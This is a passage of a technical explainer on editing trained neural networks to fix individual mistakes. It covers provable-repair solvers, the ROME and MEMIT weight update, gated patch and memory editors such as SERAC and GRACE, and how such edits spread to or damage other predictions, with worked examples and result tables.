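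| The edit example only | (0, +0.55, 0) | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.65 | −0.8 | 2.45 |
| All four | (−0.2, 0, +1.3) | 1.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −1.9 | 3.9 |

The smallest weight change that fixes the case makes the prediction for (2, 3) wrong. The change that fixes the case without causing new errors is almost three times as large, and a solver finds it only if the model's owner lists the other inputs.

### Making a deep network linear in its weights

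In a deeper network the scores are not linear in the weights. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, explain why with a tiny ReLU network. For inputs between 0 and 2, it computes

N(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

The second unit is off below x = 1 and on above it. The output therefore falls from 0 to −1 and then stays at −1, and each of these two straight pieces is a linear region. Changing the weight on x inside the second unit from 1 to 2 changes the slope of the upper piece from 0 to 1, but it also moves the boundary between the pieces from x = 1 to x = 0.5. Inputs between 0.5 and 1 are now in the upper region, where a different formula applies. Because a weight change can move inputs into a different region, finding the smallest repair is NP-hard even for a single layer.

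Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid the jumps by keeping two copies of the weights. The first copy is frozen and only determines which units are on. The second copy computes the output, using the on-off pattern from the first. Before the edit the copies are identical, so this "decoupled" network behaves exactly like the original. The editor then changes one layer of the second copy. The pattern for any given input stays fixed, so

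output after the edit = output before + JΔ

where J holds the gradients of the outputs with respect to that layer's weights. This is the first-order formula for why a fix spreads, except that here it is exact for changes of any size. (For smooth activation functions such as tanh, the second copy uses the tangent line at the point that the first copy computes.)

In their example, N(0.5) = −0.5 must move to between −1 and −0.8, and N(1.5) = −1 must move to between −0.2 and 0. Let a be the change in the first unit's weight, b the change in the second unit's weight and c the change in the second unit's constant. Then

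new N(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5a

new N(1.5) = −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c

The first condition requires a to be at least 0.6. Setting a = 0.6 lowers N(1.5) to −1.9, so 1.5b + c must add at least 1.7. Using b alone requires a change of 1.7 / 1.5, or about 1.13, while using c alone requires 1.7. The smallest repair is therefore a = 0.6, b ≈ 1.13 and c = 0, which gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2.

The owner has to keep both copies of the weights because, in an ordinary network, the new weights would switch the second unit on at x ≈ 0.47, and N(0.5) would be −0.73, which misses the target. The decoupled network has a side effect at x = 1, where the original output was −1 and the repaired output jumps from −1.6 to about −0.47.

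### Results on photographs and foggy digits

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the method on SqueezeNet, a small image classifier that they had cut down to nine ImageNet classes. It got 93.6 percent of ordinary validation images right but only 18.6 percent of 752 natural adversarial examples. They corrected up to 752 of these in one batch edit. Provable Repair and fine-tuning both corrected every listed image, at these costs:

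| Images in the batch | Provable Repair, best layer | Fine-tuning all weights, two batch sizes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3.6 points, 1.7 minutes | 8.2 to 10.2 points, 5 to 9 minutes |
| 200 | 1.1 points, 2.8 minutes | 9.6 points, 12 to 27 minutes |
| 400 | 5.1 points, 4.8 minutes | 11.1 to 13.8 points, 34 to 69 minutes |
| 752 | 5.3 points, 8.5 minutes | 13.4 to 15.4 points, 82 to 153 minutes |

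The comparison favors the solver. Its results are for whichever of ten layers had the lowest drawdown, and the same 500 or so validation images were used both to choose that layer and to report its drawdown. Finding the layer means repairing all ten, which took over four hours for the full batch when done one after another, longer than either fine-tuning run. In addition, the fine-tuning baseline changed every layer, even though repairs to early layers did much more damage than repairs to late ones. A second baseline, which fine-tuned a single layer and stopped early, caused no drawdown, but the model then classified at most 28 percent of the listed images correctly.

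The second test used a digit classifier that was 96.5 percent accurate on clear images and about 20 percent accurate on foggy ones. The conditions covered every image on the straight line from a clear digit to its foggy version, which includes every intermediate amount of fog. A solver can handle infinitely many images because the network is linear within each region. If both ends of a segment within a region meet the condition, so does everything between them, and the solver only has to check the points where the line crosses from one region to another. With 100 lines, there were 16,024 such points.

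| Editor | Drawdown, 10 lines | Gain on other foggy digits, 10 lines | Drawdown, 100 lines | Gain, 100 lines | Time, 100 lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provable Repair, second layer | 1.3 | 30.7 | 2.4 | 42.9 | 11 minutes |
| Provable Repair, third layer | 5.7 | 32.1 | 5.9 | 46.0 | 18 seconds |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 56.0 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 37.7 | 3 seconds |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 8.3 | 27.5 | 3.2 | 60.0 | 2 seconds |

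With 100 lines, the better fine-tuning run had nearly the same drawdown as the best repair, generalized much better and finished in two seconds. But fine-tuning guarantees nothing about the images between its sample points, and it gave very bad results with a poor learning rate. With 10 lines, Provable Repair's second-layer edit was better than fine-tuning on both accuracy measures. The 10-line test is closer to fixing one flawed case, although neither test made single edits.

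Guarantees over whole regions are most useful when a network has few inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur also repaired a five-input aircraft collision-avoidance network on ten flat slices of its input space where it gave unsafe advice. The repair caused no errors on 5,466 test points that the network had previously gotten right, while fine-tuning caused errors on 650.

### Repairs that keep a single set of weights

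A decoupled network needs special software to run. Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this by putting the on-off pattern into the conditions. In the small example, the second unit must stay off at x = 0.5, which adds the inequality 0.5(1 + b) − 1 + c ≤ 0. If the same three numbers can change, the smallest solution becomes a = 0.6, b = 1.2 and c = −0.1. The total change rises from 1.73 to 1.9, but the result is an ordinary network, and its output has no jump. (Their tool, APRNN, can also change the constants in later layers, and it penalizes changes in the outputs as well as in the weights.)

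APRNN corrected 100 foggy digits in each of three networks with a drawdown of 1.3 to 2.7 points, compared with 2.1 to 9.6 points for the decoupled method, which also generalized less. APRNN also scaled to large image classifiers on which the decoupled method ran out of memory. Correcting 50 natural adversarial examples at once lowered ResNet152's accuracy by 1.33 points and VGG19's by 0.72 points. Each repair took about an hour, so an owner who needs a quick fix would still start with fine-tuning.

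It can also guarantee the correct answer throughout a region with many dimensions. For each of five misclassified foggy eights, Tao and colleagues rotated the image to seven angles and required the answer "8" for every blend of the seven. Accuracy on other foggy eights, rotated in the same way, rose from 37 to 98 percent. Because these test images are all eights, a general bias toward "8" would also have raised this accuracy, but accuracy on ordinary digits of all ten kinds did not fall.

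Holding the on-off pattern constant can make the solver miss a repair that exists. If three listed inputs lie on a line in one linear region and their required outputs do not, no change to that region can satisfy all three. Tao and colleagues sometimes get around this by using the on-off pattern of a different input. A single flawed case has no such conflict, and both their method and the decoupled one are certain to find a repair.

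Later solvers are faster or handle other conditions:

- *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (2025) reports speedups of 5 to 2,000 times over earlier provable methods for listed points. It also repaired all 36 violations of safety rules over regions, compared with 8 for the best earlier method.
- Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, compute bounds on the outputs over a whole region as a function of the new weights. They used these bounds to make image classifiers and BERT models robust to small changes in a given input.
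- Tao and Thakur (2025), in *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, put hard conditions on a network's gradients instead of its outputs, including in Llama 3 and Qwen 3.
- *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) finds the smallest change to the final layer that meets fairness conditions.

### What the guarantee leaves out

These guarantees cover only the listed inputs or regions. The owner of the gun detector could list the Kenwood footage as "no gun" and a hundred images of real pistols as "gun", and the detector would classify all of them correctly after a successful repair. It could still misclassify footage from another camera or of another student.

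Nawas, Tao and Thakur (2024) show in *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* that drawdown can vary widely even when the corrections are guaranteed. Their solver edits only the final layer, and only the weights for classes that appear among the listed images. In each of four networks, they corrected a batch of 2,000 weather-damaged photographs from four classes. Every repair succeeded on all the listed images, but two vision transformers lost at most 0.01 points of accuracy, while VGG19 lost 1.03 and ResNet152 lost 11.28. They don't know why the architectures differ so much, so an owner can't infer the drawdown on a new network from these results.

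Listing inputs to protect is essential but not sufficient. In *WARP*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) repaired BERT and a smaller relative, DistilBERT, on two text-classification tasks by editing the layer before the final one. They approximated the scores as linear in that layer's weights, solved for the smallest squared change, and repeated with a fresh approximation until every condition held. Each repair corrected all of its 47 to 108 adversarial texts and protected all of the 200 or 800 others.

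The model got all of the held-out examples right before the repair, so any drop in accuracy is the share of predictions that the repair broke. WARP broke 7 to 9 percent of them on sentiment and 14 to 16 percent on the other task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Fine-tuning all the weights broke about as many, with 6 percent on sentiment and 13 to 19 percent on the other task. LoRA with the same number of adjustable weights broke only 1 to 3 percent, but it corrected 46 to 92 percent of the flawed cases. Without the protected texts, accuracy on the held-out examples fell to near zero.

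Rounding can also undo a fix. The smallest solution usually lies exactly at the limit of what the conditions allow, as −0.8 and −0.2 did in the small example, so storing the new weights at lower precision can make an output violate a condition. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) points out that a tool that searches over continuous weights and rounds afterward solves a different problem from one that searches over the rounded weights. The owner should therefore require a margin and rerun every listed input on the exact file to be deployed. Hsu and colleagues made a similar check after solving and found 14 of 800 protected texts slightly below the promised margin in one BERT model, though all still had the right label. The linear approximation caused these shortfalls, rather than rounding.

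### The least-squares update behind ROME and MEMIT

ROME and MEMIT, two widely used editors for language models, also calculate a weight change by optimization, but they protect other predictions with an average instead of a list of conditions. They edit the second matrix, W, of a feed-forward network. For each token, W takes in a vector k and returns Wk. One can think of it as a store in which k is a key and Wk the value it retrieves. Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, use the example of making a model name Singapore as the capital of Malaysia. The edit works as follows:

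1. Run the model on "The capital of Malaysia is" and record the key k that enters the chosen layer.
2. Search by gradient descent for a value v that would lead the model to answer "Singapore" if the layer returned it. The weights stay fixed during this search.
3. Change W so that k retrieves v, while other keys retrieve nearly what they did before.

For the last step, let Δ be the change in W and let k₁, k₂ and so on be keys from ordinary text. The editor minimizes

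λ × Σ ‖Δkᵢ‖² + ‖(W + Δ)k − v‖²

The first term measures how much the change disturbs existing keys, and the second how far the edited key is from its new value. Write r = v − Wk for what the layer's output still lacks, and C = Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ for the statistics of the existing keys. Both terms are quadratic in Δ, so the minimum is where the derivative is zero:

λΔC + (Δk − r)kᵀ = 0

Collecting the terms in Δ gives Δ(λC + kkᵀ) = rkᵀ, and therefore

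Δ = rkᵀ(λC + kkᵀ)⁻¹ = r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (λ + kᵀC⁻¹k)

MEMIT uses this update for a single fact, and it can also edit many facts at once and spread the change over several layers. ROME requires the edited weights to produce the new value exactly, which corresponds to λ = 0 in the last expression.

This update replaces the k in an ordinary gradient step with C⁻¹k, which shrinks k along the directions that ordinary text uses heavily. MEND learns a similar replacement from thousands of practice edits, but here it comes directly from the formula. Unlike elastic weight consolidation, the penalty also accounts for interactions between weights that feed the same output.

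### A two-dimensional case

Suppose W has a single row and maps each two-number key to one value. The key (1, 0) occurs nine times in ordinary text and the key (0, 1) once. Then C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The edit has to raise the value for k = (1, 1) by 1.

C⁻¹k is (1/9, 1), and kᵀC⁻¹k is 10/9. With λ = 0, the change is (1/9, 1) divided by 10/9, or (0.1, 0.9). The table compares this change with the shortest change that reaches the same value and with the solution for λ = 1.

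| Change in weights | Effect on the edited key | Effect on the common key | Effect on the rare key | Squared disturbance over all ten keys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest, (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| ROME's formula, (0.1, 0.9) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| MEMIT's formula with λ = 1, (0.05, 0.47) | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.25 |

ROME's formula reduces the total disturbance by almost two thirds, although its weight change is longer. It does this by moving damage from the common key to the rare one, whose value changes by 0.9 instead of 0.5. Setting λ = 1 reduces both effects but produces only about half of the requested change, so the edit may fail.

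### What the protecting statistics leave out

The standard implementation computes C from about 44 million tokens of Wikipedia text. A fact that appears only a few times in that text adds almost nothing to C, so the edit can easily damage it. If the model also writes code or medical notes, the formula does little to preserve directions that matter only for those tasks.

The statistics also contain no answers or margins, so the penalty doesn't depend on which predictions are close to flipping. No choice of C can separate keys that point in the same direction. If another question's key is 0.9 times k, its value will move 0.9 times as much as the edited one. Near misses are therefore the least protected, as with MEND.

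More text does not solve this. Gupta and colleagues edited single facts in GPT2-XL with EMMET, which extends ROME to batches, using the full 44 million tokens. The edits made the new fact more probable than the old one 99.9 percent of the time, but the score for neighboring facts staying the same was only 65.6 percent. (The usual version of this score compares the probabilities of two answers, so even an unedited model falls short of 100 percent.)

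Far less text gave nearly the same results. The matrix λC + kkᵀ must be invertible, which for a single edit in GPT2-XL requires at least 6,399 independent keys, one fewer than the length of a key. At about this minimum, success in the same test fell to 50.4 percent. Twice the minimum was enough for GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and ten times was enough for Llama-2-7B. For GPT-J, twice the minimum is about 33,000 tokens, which cuts preparation on one graphics card from 36 hours to seconds. But Gupta and colleagues did not test whether the smaller sample protects the model's general abilities, so an owner who cares about drawdown should test that first.

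An editor can also restore something closer to a strict condition in place of the average. AlphaEdit, built for long series of edits, restricts the weight change to directions that existing keys hardly use. Gradient rewiring applies a related constraint when editing graph networks.

### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

ROME and MEMIT are called "locate-then-edit" methods because their development began with a search for the layers that store a fact. The search used causal tracing, which adds noise to the model's representation of the subject so that the model loses the answer. Causal tracing then restores the internal activations at one place at a time and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. In feed-forward networks, restoring the middle layers at the subject's last token recovered the most probability, and this result guided the choice of layers to edit.

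*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that the tracing result for a fact does not predict which layer is best for editing it. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing found little sign of the fact, and tracing results added almost nothing to predictions of success that already accounted for the edited layer. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* similarly found that edits succeed in almost any layer.

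The formula for Δ suggests why, because it has no term for where the model stores the old answer, and with λ = 0 it can map any nonzero key to any value. A layer that had no part in retrieving "Kuala Lumpur" can still add enough to the model's internal state to produce "Singapore". The edit may override the original fact without removing it.

This is evidence against using tracing to choose a layer, but it does not show that tracing misidentifies where facts are stored. The choice of layer still affects generality and drawdown. The model's owner can make the same edit separately in several layers, starting from the base model each time, and keep the edit that breaks the fewest predictions on held-out inputs close to the flawed case. The owner then needs a second held-out set to measure the final drawdown, because the first was used to choose the layer.

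## Adding a patch or a memory and leaving the original weights unchanged

An editor can also leave the original weights unchanged and add a component that stores corrections. A gate checks each new input. If a stored correction seems to apply, the added component changes the output, and otherwise the base model answers as before. A lookup table has the strictest gate, which opens only for an exact match. Looser gates can apply a correction to rephrased questions or new images of the same scene, but they sometimes apply it to inputs it shouldn't affect.

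All the drawdown comes from inputs on which the gate opens:

drawdown = share of held-out inputs on which the gate opens × (accuracy on those inputs before the edit − accuracy on them after it)

Suppose the gate opens on 50 of 10,000 held-out images. If the base model got 45 of the 50 right and the edited model gets 5 right, the drawdown is 40 images, or 0.4 percentage points. It could not exceed 0.5 points, because the other 9,950 predictions cannot change. The owner of a gun detector can therefore get an upper limit on the drawdown without labels by counting how often the gate opens on ordinary footage.

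### One added neuron per mistake

Transformer-Patcher, the editor that Huang and colleagues built, adds a neuron to the model's last feed-forward network for each mistake. The neuron has a key k_p, a constant b_p and a value v_p. For a vector q entering the network, it computes a score s and adds a multiple of its value to the output:

s(q) = q · k_p + b_p

new output = old output + Act(s(q)) × v_p

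Act is the network's activation function. With ReLU, Act(s) is zero whenever s is negative, so the neuron then adds nothing to the output. The tested models use GELU, a smoother function that is only close to zero for clearly negative scores. The patch is in the last layer, so no later layer can cancel the correction. A classifier needs one neuron per mistake, while a text generator needs one for each wrong token, up to five per edit.

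A patch can solve the earlier example with two weights, where fine-tuning on (1, 2) always broke the prediction for (2, 3). Give the neuron the key (−2, −0.5), the constant 3.2 and the value 10:

| Input | Right answer | Score before | s | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 2), the edit example | yes | −1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| (2, 3) | no | −1 | −2.3 | −1 |
| (1, 4) | no | −3 | −0.8 | −3 |
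| (2, −1) | yes | 3 | −0.3 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | no | −1 | 2.7 | 26 |

The first four predictions are now correct. But the neuron also activates for (0, 1), and much more strongly than for the edit example, because s is positive on half of the plane. We don't know whether the neuron stays inactive on inputs we haven't checked.

Huang and colleagues build this check into the training of each patch, which minimizes

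total loss = edit loss + activation loss + 10 × memory loss

The edit loss is the model's usual loss on the edit example. The activation loss is exp(−s(qₑ)), where qₑ is the vector for the edit example, so lowering it opens the gate there. For the memory loss, the editor keeps the vectors qᵢ of 40,000 other examples and looks at the 1,000 with the highest values. Leaving out constant factors,

memory loss = average of exp(s(qᵢ)) + average of exp(s(qᵢ) − s(qₑ))

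The first term lowers the score on the stored examples, and the second keeps it below the score on the edit example. Only the highest values count, so training focuses on the stored examples most likely to activate the patch by mistake.

To test the memory loss, Huang and colleagues removed it or replaced it with a KL penalty on the model's outputs. They made about 60 corrections in a row to a fact-checking model and about 140 to a question-answering model:

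| Patch training | Test accuracy retained, fact-checking | Test accuracy retained, questions | Rephrasings corrected, fact-checking | Rephrasings corrected, questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the memory loss | 100.0% | 99.6% | 82% | 82% |
| With a KL penalty instead | 99.8% | 71.0% | 76% | 69% |
| With neither | 84.4% | 15.4% | 94% | 94% |

Without the memory loss, the patches corrected more rephrasings because they activated on almost any input. The question-answering model's accuracy fell from 23.1 percent to about 3.6 percent, even though none of its original weights had changed. The KL penalty did worse than the memory loss, partly because it requires running whole examples through the model, which limits how many it can use at once. The memory loss needs only an inner product for each stored vector.

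### SERAC: a trained gate and a second model

A patch can only push the output in one fixed direction. SERAC, which Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, can work out a new answer for each input. It stores every edit as text and adds two small models. The scope classifier estimates the probability that an input falls under a stored edit, and the counterfactual model reads an edit together with the input and answers as if the edit were true. For each input:

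1. The scope classifier compares the input with every stored edit.
2. If the highest probability is below 0.5, the base model answers.
3. Otherwise, the counterfactual model answers, using the edit with the highest probability.

After an edit that names Boris Johnson as the British prime minister, the counterfactual model can also answer "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?", although the answer is a country and not the stored name. The classifier and the counterfactual model train separately on practice edits. The classifier learns from pairs of an edit and an input, labeled as related or unrelated, and the counterfactual model learns only from the related pairs.

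SERAC doesn't need the base model's weights or gradients, so it can also correct a model that the owner can only query. Mitchell and colleagues moved one trained SERAC between T5 models of different sizes with almost no change in its results.

The main tests of SERAC make ten edits at once. On ordinary questions, it answered 98.6 percent of related inputs correctly and changed 0.9 percent of the predictions on unrelated ones. A single edit should do about as well or slightly better, because the gate has fewer stored edits to wrongly match with an unrelated input. The plotted results show almost no decline from 1 to 75 edits.

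### GRACE: a radius around each correction

GRACE, from Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, needs no practice edits. It wraps one layer of the model and corrects a mistake as follows:

1. Record the activations that enter the layer on the edit example. This is the key.
2. Search by 100 steps of gradient descent for a value that gives the right answer when it replaces the layer's output.
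3. Store the key and the value with a radius.

If a later input's activations fall within the radius of the nearest key, the stored value replaces the layer's output; otherwise, the layer computes its output as usual. In a text generator, the replacement applies only to the last token of the prompt.

New edits can be close to old ones, so GRACE has a rule for adjusting the radii. Let d be the distance from the new edit to the nearest key, ε that key's radius, and ε₀ the default radius.

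- If d is greater than ε + ε₀, GRACE adds a new key with radius ε₀.
- If d is smaller and both edits have the same answer, GRACE enlarges the old radius to ε + ε₀, which is enough to cover the new input.
- If d is smaller and the answers differ, GRACE adds a new key and sets both radii to d/2, so that they no longer overlap.

Suppose a gun detector's activations lie on a line and the edit example, an image of a harmless gesture, is at 0. Three other harmless images that the detector gets wrong are at −2.6, 0.6 and 1.4. Two images of real pistols, which it gets right, are at 1.8 and 2.9.

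| Radius | Harmless images corrected | Pistols newly missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| 1.5 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| 2.0 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| 3.0 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |

Any radius that corrects all three harmless images also makes the model miss a pistol, because the pistol at 1.8 is closer to the key than the harmless image at −2.6 is.

Suppose the owner chose a radius of 3.0, then notices the missed pistol at 1.8 and corrects that too. The two keys have different answers, so both radii shrink to 0.9. The first key now covers only the harmless image at 0.6. The image at −2.6 goes back to the base model, which raises a false alarm. Worse, the image at 1.4 now lies within the pistol's radius and gets the stored answer "gun".

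Hartvigsen and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they compared default radii of 0.1 and 3.0 on a small T5 model. The larger radius corrected more unseen rephrasings, but the model lost more of its original accuracy.

### Results for single edits

In *MEMOIR*, Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025) tested several editors on single zsRE questions. They ran DEFER, a simpler editor based on SERAC, but not SERAC itself. WISE stores edits in a copy of one of the model's weight matrices. They included ROME, which changes the original weights, for comparison. Each cell gives the scores on the edit example, its rephrasings and unrelated questions.

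| Editor | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DEFER | 82%, 86%, 68% | 59%, 68%, 79% |
| GRACE | 100%, 46%, 100% | 100%, 36%, 100% |
| WISE | 92%, 84%, 100% | 98%, 97%, 100% |
| ROME | 99%, 96%, 96% | 79%, 77%, 98% |

GRACE fixes the edit example every time and leaves unrelated answers unchanged, but it often fails on rephrasings. Its 46 percent score on rephrasings may overstate the edit's effect, because an unedited model also scores above zero on such questions, as GPT2-XL did in the earlier test.

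DEFER disturbs about a third of the unrelated answers on Llama-3-8B. After 100 edits, its score on unrelated questions rises to 100 percent, but its success on the edits falls to 33 percent. DEFER doesn't have SERAC's large set of practice edits, which probably explains much of the difference from SERAC's own results. A model owner who can't supply practice edits is unlikely to get those results either.

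### Near misses that open the gate

The unrelated questions in zsRE are an easy test for a gate because they share neither topic nor wording with the edit. SERAC's gate, a scope classifier, did much worse on closely related inputs. In fact-checking, it wrongly treated 0.7 percent of random claims as covered by the edit, but 29.4 percent of claims that resembled it. In question answering, the counterfactual model, which handles inputs the gate judges to be covered, was right on only 4.2 percent of questions that resembled the edit but fell outside its scope, so SERAC depends almost entirely on its gate to protect those answers.

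SERAC's faster gate is a classifier that turns the edit and the input into separate vectors and compares them. In fact-checking, it changed 24.7 percent of the predictions that should have stayed the same. A slower classifier that reads the two texts together changed 7.4 percent. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a single vector can hardly capture the difference between "105,000" and "111,000" coronavirus deaths.

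Gates that compare activations have a related weakness, because activations partly reflect wording. In *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*, Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024) give the example of an edit to "The twin city of Pittsburgh is", which is often closer to "The twin city of Portsmouth is" than to the rephrasing "Pittsburgh is a twin city of". For each of 500 CounterFact edits, they compared one rephrasing with one near miss like the Portsmouth prompt. The near miss was closer in 46 percent of cases for T5-small, 11 percent for Llama-2-7B and 10 percent for GPT2-XL. In those cases, any radius that includes the rephrasing also includes the near miss. *Model Editing for LLMs4Code* (2024) found the same problem in CodeLlama, a model that writes code. Its distances to rephrasings overlapped heavily with its distances to inputs that should stay unaffected.

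A gate that works on one kind of near miss can fail completely on another. In *When to Write and When to Suppress*, Zhang and Huang (2026) compared gates for an editor that adds the corrected fact to the prompt. On CounterFact, where near misses are about other subjects, a gate that looked for the subject's name stayed closed for 98 percent of them, while a gate based on sentence similarity stayed closed for only 49 percent. On zsRE, they used near misses about the same subject, such as a question about a person's employer after an edit to the person's birthplace. The name-based gate opened for all of these, while the similarity gate stayed closed for 90 percent.

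Even with the similarity gate, the better of the two, adding the stored fact to the prompt reduced Llama-3.1-8B's score on zsRE near misses from 82 to 76 percent. Zhang and Huang raised it to 88 percent with a second adapter that favors the original answers. But this adapter also acts on inputs that the gate rejects, so the base model no longer answers them on its own, and the drawdown formula no longer applies.

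Images are harder still. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* includes a test that keeps the question and swaps in an unrelated image. After a series of edits, GRACE preserved 28 to 71 percent of the previously correct answers, depending on the model. BalancEdit, which sets a separate radius for each edit using a rephrased question and a black image, preserved 34 to 52 percent. The models represented different medical cases very similarly (average cosine similarity was around 0.8), which leaves little room between a corrected case and similar ones that shouldn't change. The best radius also differed by orders of magnitude between models, so an owner can't reuse a setting from another model.

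In one case, BalancEdit corrected a diagnosis of consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) on a patient's scan. Three months later the patient's lungs were healthy, but the gate opened for the new scan and the model again reported consolidation. A gun detector could fail in the same way, because the same camera can show a pistol or a bag of chips in the same hand and the same corridor. Before setting a radius, the detector's owner should measure how far the edit example is from both real pistols and harmless objects.

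### Newer gates and memories

One remedy is to train the space in which the gate measures distance. PENME, the editor that Rizwan and colleagues propose, passes the activations through a small network that pulls rephrasings toward their edit and pushes near misses away. Each edit gets its own radius, equal to the distance of its farthest training rephrasing plus a small allowance. They made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-2-7B:

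| Editor | Rephrasings corrected | Near misses unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRACE | 0.2% | 99.7% |
| SERAC | 65.1% | 37.2% |
| PENME | 90.6% | 86.9% |

PENME has by far the best balance, but it still changes about one near miss in eight. Its network was trained on other rephrasings and near misses of the same edits, and a model owner with one wrong prediction to correct would have to write those examples first. When Rizwan and colleagues trained the network on other CounterFact edits and then froze it, PENME corrected 81.8 percent of rephrasings and left 87.1 percent of near misses unchanged. With the frozen network, performance on zsRE fell much further, from 96.6 to 79.2 percent on rephrasings and from 98.7 to 71.6 percent on unrelated questions. The gate should therefore be trained on inputs like those it will receive in use.

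MEMOIR, Wang and colleagues' editor, compares patterns of activity instead of distances. It adds a second weight matrix, initially all zeros, next to one of the model's feed-forward matrices. For each prompt, it finds the 4,096 largest of the 14,336 activations entering the layer, and a fixed shuffle maps them to 4,096 columns of the new matrix. An edit changes only the columns selected by its prompt. When the model receives a new prompt, MEMOIR compares that prompt's selection with those of the stored edits. If the overlap with the closest one reaches a threshold, the model adds the output of that edit's columns. Otherwise, it ignores the new matrix. Two random selections of this size would share about 29 percent of their columns, so the threshold must be higher.

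In the single-edit test above, MEMOIR scored between 99 and 100 percent on all three measures for both models. Its scores also fall less than those of most editors over a long series of edits. After 15,000 edits, Llama-3-8B scored 87 percent on the edit examples, 78 percent on rephrasings and 98 percent on unrelated questions. Turning off the gate after 1,000 edits reduced the score on unrelated questions from 100 to 68 percent, so the gate provides much of the protection. But these unrelated questions are also the easy kind, and MEMOIR's scores on near misses could be much lower.

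*Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents RILKE, which trains a small module for each edit to shift the model's internal representation at one layer. During training, RILKE adds random noise to that representation and penalizes changes in the output, so that the correction also works for inputs that differ slightly from the edit example. A gate applies a module only if the input's cosine similarity to a stored edit exceeds 0.9. The gate sent over 93 percent of rephrasings to the right module and rejected over 98 percent of unrelated inputs.

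After 1,000 edits to Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 63.3 percent to 62.2 percent with RILKE, 59.4 percent with GRACE, and 58.4 percent with WISE. Yet in the same study, GRACE and WISE had perfect locality scores on unrelated zsRE questions. The two tests used different edits, but the results are still a good reason to measure drawdown on the model's actual tasks instead of relying on a locality score.

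*Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes VICE, an editor for questions about images. It retrieves the closest stored edit, then separately checks whether that edit applies. *REPAIR* (2025) trains its gate to separate, by a margin, inputs that should use the added memory from those that should not.

### Storage, delay and removal

The corrections take up little space. SERAC needs about 3 kilobytes per edit, and GRACE stores 1,537 numbers per key in a T5 model with 60 million weights. Transformer-Patcher made BERT-base 1.4 percent larger after 998 corrections. RILKE's modules for 1,000 edits take up 96 megabytes. Sharing modules between similar edits reduces this to 29 megabytes, but the corrections then work slightly less well on rephrasings.

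SERAC's two extra models take up a much larger, fixed amount of memory. They increased memory use from 2.96 to 3.47 gigabytes for T5-large and from 0.44 to 1.18 gigabytes for BERT-base, so they are easier to justify when the base model is large.

Every input has to go through the gate, even if it needs no correction. With SERAC's fast classifier, an ordinary question took 92 milliseconds instead of 87. A question that fell under an edit took only 31, because the counterfactual model is smaller than the base model. With ten stored edits, the slower classifier increased fact-checking time from 7 to 19 milliseconds, and it has to process the input again for each additional edit. GRACE made a small T5 model 1.32 times slower on average, and the delay stayed about the same as the memory grew to roughly 4,500 keys. An edit took 0.13 seconds with GRACE on GPT2-XL. Transformer-Patcher took 7.1 seconds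 per edit on the fact-checking model and 18.9 on the question-answering model.

An owner can usually undo a correction by deleting its entry, without touching the base model. GRACE is a partial exception, because deleting one of two neighboring keys does not restore the other's radius from before they were split. Huang and colleagues suggest using patches as an immediate fix, then fine-tuning the original model on the accumulated mistakes and removing the patches. This keeps the model small, but the fine-tuned model must be tested again for drawdown because its original weights have changed.

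## Editing graph neural networks, where one fix reaches many other nodes

A graph neural network makes predictions about the nodes of a graph, such as papers that cite each other or products that customers buy together. In node classification, each node has features, which often record the words in the paper or in the product's reviews, and the network gives the node a label, such as the paper's subject. The same method can assess credit risk or detect fake news, where a single wrong label may have serious consequences.

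Before classifying a node, the network combines the node's features with those of its neighbors, a process known as message passing. In a graph convolutional network (GCN), one layer computes

new features of node i = ReLU( Σⱼ (features of node j) × W / √(dᵢdⱼ) )

The sum runs over node i and its neighbors, W is the layer's weight matrix, and dᵢ is one plus the number of neighbors of node i. The result is roughly an average over these nodes. A second layer does the same with the new features, so a two-layer network uses information from up to two links away. GraphSAGE, another common design, processes a node's own features separately from those of its neighbors.

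Message passing improves accuracy on Cora, a graph of 2,485 papers. A GCN labels 89.4 percent of the test papers correctly, compared with 71.8 percent for a plain network that uses only each paper's own words.

### How shared neighbors spread an edit

Suppose nodes A and B are not linked but share one neighbor, C, whose features are (1, 1). A classifier with two weights scores each node. With message passing, the classifier's input is the average of the node's features and C's.

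| Node | Own features | Average with C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, the edit example | (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) |
| B | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1) |

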